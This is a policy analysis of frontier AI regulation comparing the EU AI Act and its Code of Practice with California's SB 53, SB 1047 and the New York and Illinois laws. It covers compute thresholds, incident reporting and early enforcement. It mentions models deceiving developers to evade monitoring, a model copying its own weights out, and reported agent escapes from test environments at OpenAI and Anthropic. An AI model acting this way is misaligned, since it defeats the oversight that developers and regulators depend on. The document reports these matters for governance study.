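Both laws mainly use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, to identify which companies must manage the defined risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and its total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from feedback on its answers).

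Outsiders can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In designs that use only part of the model for each token, only the parameters in that part count.

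| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Just under the EU line |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Over the EU line, under California's |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Over both |

The first model would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on 16.7 trillion tokens, about 11 percent more. Near the threshold, the estimation method can therefore affect whether a model counts as over it. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines includes one method based on the hardware used and another based on the model's architecture.

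California's $500 million revenue test separates "frontier developers", which have basic duties such as reporting incidents, from "large frontier developers", which must also publish a safety framework. The test counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a small developer owned by a large company still counts as large.

Legislators wrote in the act that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, but a new company could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous model before it sold much. The New York bill awaiting the governor's decision in 2025 instead covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it would have applied to a rich start-up with no sales.

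### Why compute is a weak proxy

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is only loosely related to what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A developer can also improve a model's answers by having it do more calculation each time someone uses it, which doesn't add to the training total.

The danger also depends on where people use a model. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, a study of the AI Act, Stockholm University legal scholar Carey (2025) points out that a model below the EU threshold could be dangerous in critical infrastructure, while one above it might pose no systemic risk.

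The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It was discussing the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but the 10^25 threshold has the same weakness.

The main argument for setting the threshold by compute is that a developer knows the figure early. Developers plan their computing budgets months ahead, but nobody can test what a model can do before it exists. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission relied on this argument when it explained why companies can foresee crossing the threshold and notify the Commission in time. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is "reasonably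 straightforward for providers to estimate", according to the guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must examine a model for dangers, but compute does not measure how dangerous the model is. Using a threshold this way will lead to mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can correct them.

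The EU can correct a model's classification in either direction. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's autonomy, training data and number of business users. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they discussed loss of control, among other subjects, in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

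SB 53 has neither correction. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. The legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### Changing the thresholds

The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers the original law gives it, but it has been slow to do so. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

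In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which drew on a report of an internal note. Two months later it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission's web page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated text of the Act from 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

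The delay matters because more models exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Carey counted about 25 models above it in 2025. If the number rises much further, the duties will apply to models that are no longer among the most advanced, even though the definition of high-impact capabilities was supposed to single out the most advanced ones.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change these definitions directly, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The department must favour definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, so it will probably find it hard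 to replace compute as a criterion.

### Does "systemic risk" leave too much open?

Carey's larger complaint is that EU legislators did not know what these models would do to society and, instead of resolving that uncertainty, made it a permanent part of the legal definition. "High-impact" means as capable as the best models, so the standard moves whenever a better model appears. The compute threshold is based on past models but is used to classify future ones. Neither criterion specifies the harm that a company should prevent.

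He compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, an example from the legal theorists King and Thornhill. The rules let small fish escape because scientists thought this would preserve the stock. Experts later questioned whether removing the largest fish and their genes was wise. Even a precise law can be wrong if it rests on unsettled science, and the science of general-purpose AI is less settled than the science behind the fishing rules was.

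Carey also objects that the Act leaves much of the work of identifying systemic risks to the Code and to companies' own assessments. He expects companies to concentrate on dangers they can measure. He points to the third draft of the Code, which moved fundamental rights from the risks companies must assess to those they might consider.

The final Code supports part of this argument. Fundamental rights are still not among the four risks that companies must always assess. But those four are much more specific than the Act about what to look for, and one of them, harmful manipulation, is hard to measure. The Code is voluntary, so it has reduced the uncertainty mostly for companies that follow it. The Commission has not hurried to reduce it for everyone else. According to LexisNexis, the same internal note that made the compute review a priority lowered the priority of work on the criteria for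 systemic risk.

There is also a case for leaving the definition open. Critics now call the most precise part of the EU scheme, the 10^25 figure, outdated, while the phrase "most advanced" still describes the right models. An exact list of harms, like California's, which leaves out mass manipulation, would have had the same problem. Uncertainty about coverage also matters less for the largest developers, whose main models are well above any plausible threshold.

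Another criticism is that risk-based law does not fit general-purpose AI at all. The rest of the AI Act sorts software by use, with stricter rules for medical devices than for video games. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the legislators sorted models by capability, in a chapter added late in the negotiations, and created only two classes, models with systemic risk and models without it. Carey sees this as giving up the central idea of risk-based law, that duties should grow in proportion to danger.

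He also finds a gap between the two parts of the Act. The duties to manage systemic risk fall on the company that makes the model. A company that builds a product on that model may have few duties if the product's use counts as low-risk, even though the product exposes the public to the model's dangers. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) keeps this division, since it applies to models, not AI systems.

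The practical case for this division is that the developer is usually the only company that can examine the model thoroughly or retrain it, and one assessment there can protect thousands of products. Carey concedes that heavier duties for the companies that build on models could overburden small firms and divide responsibility among too many companies. Companies' own frameworks partly match precautions to risk, since they require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous, but the company itself decides how much precaution each level of danger requires.

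### What counts as a critical safety incident

Besides planning for catastrophes, developers in California must report certain events to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 calls these critical safety incidents and recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the parameters that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
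2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically and that the first three kinds of incident all require actual harm. If a foreign government steals the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody is injured, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Nor does it have to report a model that escapes its control but neither hurts nor deceives anyone.

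The fourth kind is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, and it has several conditions, all of which must hold at once. Deception is hard to establish in software, because it seems to depend on what the model was trying to do. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often could not tell whether an event met the conditions until they had the information that a report is supposed to provide. (A later section applies the four categories to the Hugging Face intrusion.)

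They conclude that the bar is too high because, if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not have learned from the news. This criticism is strong for incident reporting but much weaker for the definition of catastrophic risk, where the 50-death figure mostly determines what companies must plan for in advance. In the first and third categories, a single injury is enough.

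The EU's general definition of a "serious incident" is broader and includes a single death, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But it still requires actual harm, so a theft of model weights that hurt nobody might not qualify there either.

A narrow definition does have advantages. Models often behave strangely in testing, and an office that received a report of every episode might miss the important ones. Under a broad definition, the companies that test most thoroughly would also have the most to report, which could discourage testing. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception addresses that worry.

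But the first of these arguments would be stronger if the reports were demanding. California requires little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures and using wider ones for a brief notice like this. Wider categories would also fit the legislators' stated aim of informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", since a risk that has already killed someone is no longer emerging.

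Large developers must file quarterly risk summaries that cover their internal use of models, so the summaries could reveal some dangers earlier. But each summary depends on what the company chose to assess and may omit an unexpected event.

Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to adjust the reporting rules as experience accumulates. SB 53 gives no agency that power over the definition of an incident. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers which models and companies fall under the law, but the act does not require the department to reconsider the four kinds of incident or the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

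## The European Union: from product rules to duties on the most capable models

The AI Act began as a product-safety law with no rules for models. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021 and sorted AI by use. The proposal would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit any of its categories. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added the duties on the most capable models when they amended the proposal.

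Warnings of catastrophe are only one possible cause of that change. ChatGPT's popularity and complaints about copyright reached legislators in the same months.

### How models came into the Act

The Council acted first, adding rules for "general purpose AI systems" in its position of 6 December 2022. Makers of these systems would have had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems if customers might use them for high-risk tasks, and the Commission would have settled the details afterwards. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, and the pause letter and the extinction statement came months later, so none of these can explain the text. The governments were mainly deciding who in the supply chain should be responsible, because a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model usually cannot inspect or repair that model. The Future of Life Institute, which worried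 about catastrophe, had argued since 2021 for covering general-purpose systems, but the Council's rules did not single out catastrophic dangers.

ChatGPT's influence is much clearer in the Parliament's text. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators and started a debate on whether general-purpose AI needed its own laws. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted a draft with rules for "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The draft would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have required makers of models that generate text or images to publish a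 summary of the copyrighted material they trained on, a duty that plainly came from the copyright dispute.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the members of the Parliament involved, said the aim was to cover the whole chain from model to product. According to Gstrein and colleagues, developers could then catch problems such as language bias early, whatever the model's eventual use. That reasoning does not depend on a risk of catastrophe. Even the phrase "systemic risk" was used in a 2023 report by Maham and Küspert, which Gstrein and colleagues summarise, to mean the concentration of power in a few companies, social disruption and growing uniformity of opinion, rather than catastrophe.

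The warnings also reached the people drafting the Parliament's text. In April 2023, three weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act replied in an open letter. They distanced themselves from the more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised rules designed for foundation models. The call for a pause may have added urgency, but the Parliament had already taken up the subject because of ChatGPT, and the members might well have written the same rules without it.

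In autumn 2023 several governments tried to weaken the Parliament's approach. France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain among the governments that challenged the Parliament, although it held the Council's presidency and had to broker a deal. The dispute was mostly about what regulation would cost European companies, and much less about how likely a catastrophe was.

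The negotiators reached a two-tier compromise on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also manage large-scale dangers. This limit made the heavier duties easier for the objecting governments to accept, because in 2023 very few models, probably none of them European, were large enough to fall into the upper tier.

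The 2023 debate on catastrophe most clearly influenced the list of dangers that this upper tier covers. Recital 110's wording on control and "alignment with human intent" also appears in the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November 2023, five weeks before the deal. The recital describes these dangers as identified by "international approaches", so the negotiators almost certainly took them from the summit. The summit is very unlikely to have dealt with loss of control without the warnings from scientists and executives.

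ChatGPT is thus the better explanation for why the Act regulates models at all, and the warnings help to explain which dangers developers must look for. The warnings had less effect than campaigners might claim, but the Code of Practice later cited the same recital for its choice of the four risks that companies must always assess.

### What the law itself requires

The Parliament approved the compromise in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027. A provider whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and Article 55 then gives it four duties:

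- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

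The article sets no deadline in days for reporting an incident, and it does not specify who should test the model or how much risk is too much. Legislators left these questions to a Code of Practice, partly because methods for testing models change faster than the EU can amend a law.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs of working groups that the Commission had set up wrote the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). One of them, Yoshua Bengio, had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023.

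A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. For each of the four main risks, it defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one level higher than its model has reached, and describes the safeguards each level would require. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

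For each risk, the company then develops scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests must include some open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of questions would miss abilities nobody expected.

Under the Code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and meanwhile withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. This is the strongest provision in the chapter because it covers release as well as documentation. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them to the AI Office, which can dispute them, but the company does not need the Office's approval before selling the model.

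The company sets out its reasoning in a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on sale. The report contains:

- the argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold
- the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
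- the company's plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

The random samples let officials see what the model did in cases the company did not pick. A company acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply the core of its argument at once.

Under the Code, a company must explain every change to its framework or to a model report in a changelog, with a version number and a date, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. It must review the framework at least once a year and update the report on its most capable model every six months unless little has changed. A serious incident or a near miss can also require an update. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives companies thirty days to publish a changed framework. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only where this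 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so much of the documentation it produces may never become public. This makes the Code's effects harder for outsiders to study than those of SB 53.

Each company states which attackers its security is meant to keep out. These must include insiders and criminal groups. The Code describes a criminal group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one attack. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

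The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

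A company has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It then owes the AI Office an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The second row removes most of the doubt about whether a theft of weights that injured nobody is reportable in the EU, at least for companies that have signed. (A later section applies these deadlines to the Hugging Face intrusion.)

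Much of the chapter depends on the phrase "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define it as research, governance and technology that go beyond best practice, and they define best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept. The standard will therefore rise if the leading companies improve their methods, without the Commission having to rewrite the Code. But if they all neglect the same problem, the Commission will find it harder to argue that one of them has fallen short.

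### Who signed, and what they gained

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. When the Code was published, the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other companies would have, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does require the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets fines. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

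About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies that probably have no model in the upper tier.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest, according to TechInformed. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Musk had also signed the pause letter in 2023.

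Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and none of the best-known Chinese developers appears on the 2026 list. The signatories therefore do not include the makers of the strongest models that anyone can download. Meta and these developers still have the duties in Article 55 if they offer models above the threshold in the EU, but they have not committed to the Code's deadlines or its rule on when to proceed.

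The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The signatures do not show that developers changed their conduct much, because the leading ones already had safety frameworks by 2025 and signing was the easiest way to satisfy a law that would apply to them anyway. For most of them, the new part was reporting to a regulator, with unredacted documents and fixed deadlines.

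### Late standards and the AI Omnibus

For high-risk systems, companies were supposed to rely on European standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that the Commission has formally recognised, it can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025.

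They missed the deadline, for several reasons. The Commission made its request before legislators had agreed on the final text of the Act. The committees work by consensus among experts from many countries, most of whom have other jobs. They also had to turn requirements about fundamental rights, which standards for machines or toys seldom involve, into something an engineer can check. In October 2025 the two organisations shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

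The Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models. Under the Act, developers of these models can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for such models exists, so the delay affects these developers much less than it affects, say, a company that sells hiring software.

The Commission's main argument for postponing the high-risk rules was that the standards were missing. In November 2025 it proposed amendments that would make the start date depend on whether the standards were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The final version, the AI Omnibus, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

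The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. The model rules, a late addition, therefore already apply, while the high-risk rules that formed the core of the 2021 proposal do not yet. This difference in timing does not prove that European leaders now worry more about catastrophe than about biased hiring software, because the high-risk rules affect far more companies and depend on standards that did not exist. The model rules affect only a few large developers, most of which had signed the Code.

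### The first months of enforcement

Before it could enforce the rules, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a company's staff discuss its risk management. The European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after enforcement began.

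Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers, which it can use in stages. It can demand information, then test a model itself, and then order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines. Before August, access to models depended on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for example, had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe.

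The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since developers know far more about their models than officials do, employees could use this channel to reveal problems that their company's own reports leave out.

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. That date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than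 30 companies had already been sent requests. The later date probably comes from the public announcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, posted about the enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data, and Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. If so, the Commission contacted most of the companies in the first round of enforcement about copyright and training data rather than catastrophic risk.

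The timing of the requests does not by itself show that the summer's hacking incidents caused them, although news reports linked the two. The AI Office would probably have sent many of the same requests without the incidents, because the 2 August start date had been in the law for two years and missing training summaries are unrelated to escaped agents.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that on 6 November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen complained that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She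 added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

These answers suggest that incident reporting has only partly worked. The Commission received reports that it might not have received without the law, but they were too incomplete for officials to judge how common such escapes were.

Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. The Code does commit its signatories to outside testing, with exceptions, so a company that has not signed it could dispute her reading.

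In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources dated the questions about the incidents to October, though Virkkunen's own account is more specific. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, which it had received on 24 November.

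The two companies would have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from developing a model. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code's signatories also accepted that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission's case is stronger for any model already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption covers only the period before sale. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, which *EU AI Act enforcement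 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls a flagship. Timing could be another problem, since the intrusions the two companies disclosed in July happened before the Commission could fine anyone. A court may have to settle both points.

### Can the AI Office do the job?

About 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff are specialists who can judge whether a model is dangerous. The reported figures are close, but they count slightly different things. Stan reported in July 2026 that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 employees, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. In June, Virkkunen had put the number working on AI safety at 40 out of 140.

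The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, told Soares that the staff should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems feasible, since forty specialists could closely read the model reports of half a dozen companies, though they could not repeat all the tests behind them.

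The Commission is trying to depend less on what companies report. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it said in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. It has not announced that it has tested any model under its new powers.

Politics may limit enforcement as much as staffing does. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Formal proceedings against two leading American developers would probably provoke him again. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the Commission enforced the rules for years. After four months, the Commission had asked many questions but had not publicly ordered a developer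 to change anything.

Virkkunen does not seem to act mainly out of fear of extinction. In an October interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she suggested that companies' warnings about human extinction could be part of their marketing, but said that a company which considers its system very dangerous should not sell it. She thought the main current risks were in cybersecurity and feared that later models could help terrorists or make biological weapons easier to develop.

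## The United States: state transparency laws and the dispute in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's rules for models, so developers answer mainly to state law. The three states with comprehensive frontier-model laws (California, New York and Illinois) have focused on what companies must disclose, though California's legislators first tried to go beyond disclosure.

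### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a detailed safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits.

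The bill also prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A court would have decided whether the remaining risk was reasonable, so a company could have followed its own safety plan and still broken the law. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

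Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

SB 53 does not address that last objection, because it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover.

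### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect incident reports. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow these recommendations. Committee amendments in July 2025 strengthened the bill, but legislators narrowed it before the final vote that September.

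| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopted before training | Published | Published, by large developers only |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release or use | No rule | No rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Company discloses whether it has it | No rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
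| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Risks from internal use | Assessed before use | Assessments published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |

Legislators weakened the recommendation on outside assessment the most. The July amendments added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators later dropped the audits. In a second analysis under the same title, from September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this and the other late changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

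A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the company reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The act prescribes no standard for any of these subjects, but a company must comply with its framework once it has published it.

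Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

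These reports are due only when a company makes a model available to a third party. A model kept for internal use needs none, even if it is more capable than anything on sale. For internal models, SB 53 relies on summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot read these summaries, and the state must restrict access to officials who need the information.

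Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer who finds a serious problem but has no safety role may fall outside these protections, though California's general whistleblower law would still cover reports of illegal conduct.

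### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The expert group described its approach as "trust but verify". The approach starts from what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that turn out to be useless because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait for proof of danger, that proof may come in the form of a catastrophe.

SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose what they did and found. Government bodies can then check the claims, and legislators can write stricter rules if the evidence supports them.

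The enacted law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they say. It gives no state office the power to inspect or test a model. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would usually need an employee or an outside researcher to report one. The law also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Audits would have given the state regular information that did not depend on the company or a whistleblower.

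Ziosi acknowledges much of this, calling the law a first step and writing that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reports on serious incidents. Some of the promised evidence is also not due until 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and the attorney general must begin doing the same for whistleblower reports.

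### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments she sought, which removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53.

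Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in any state.

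| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
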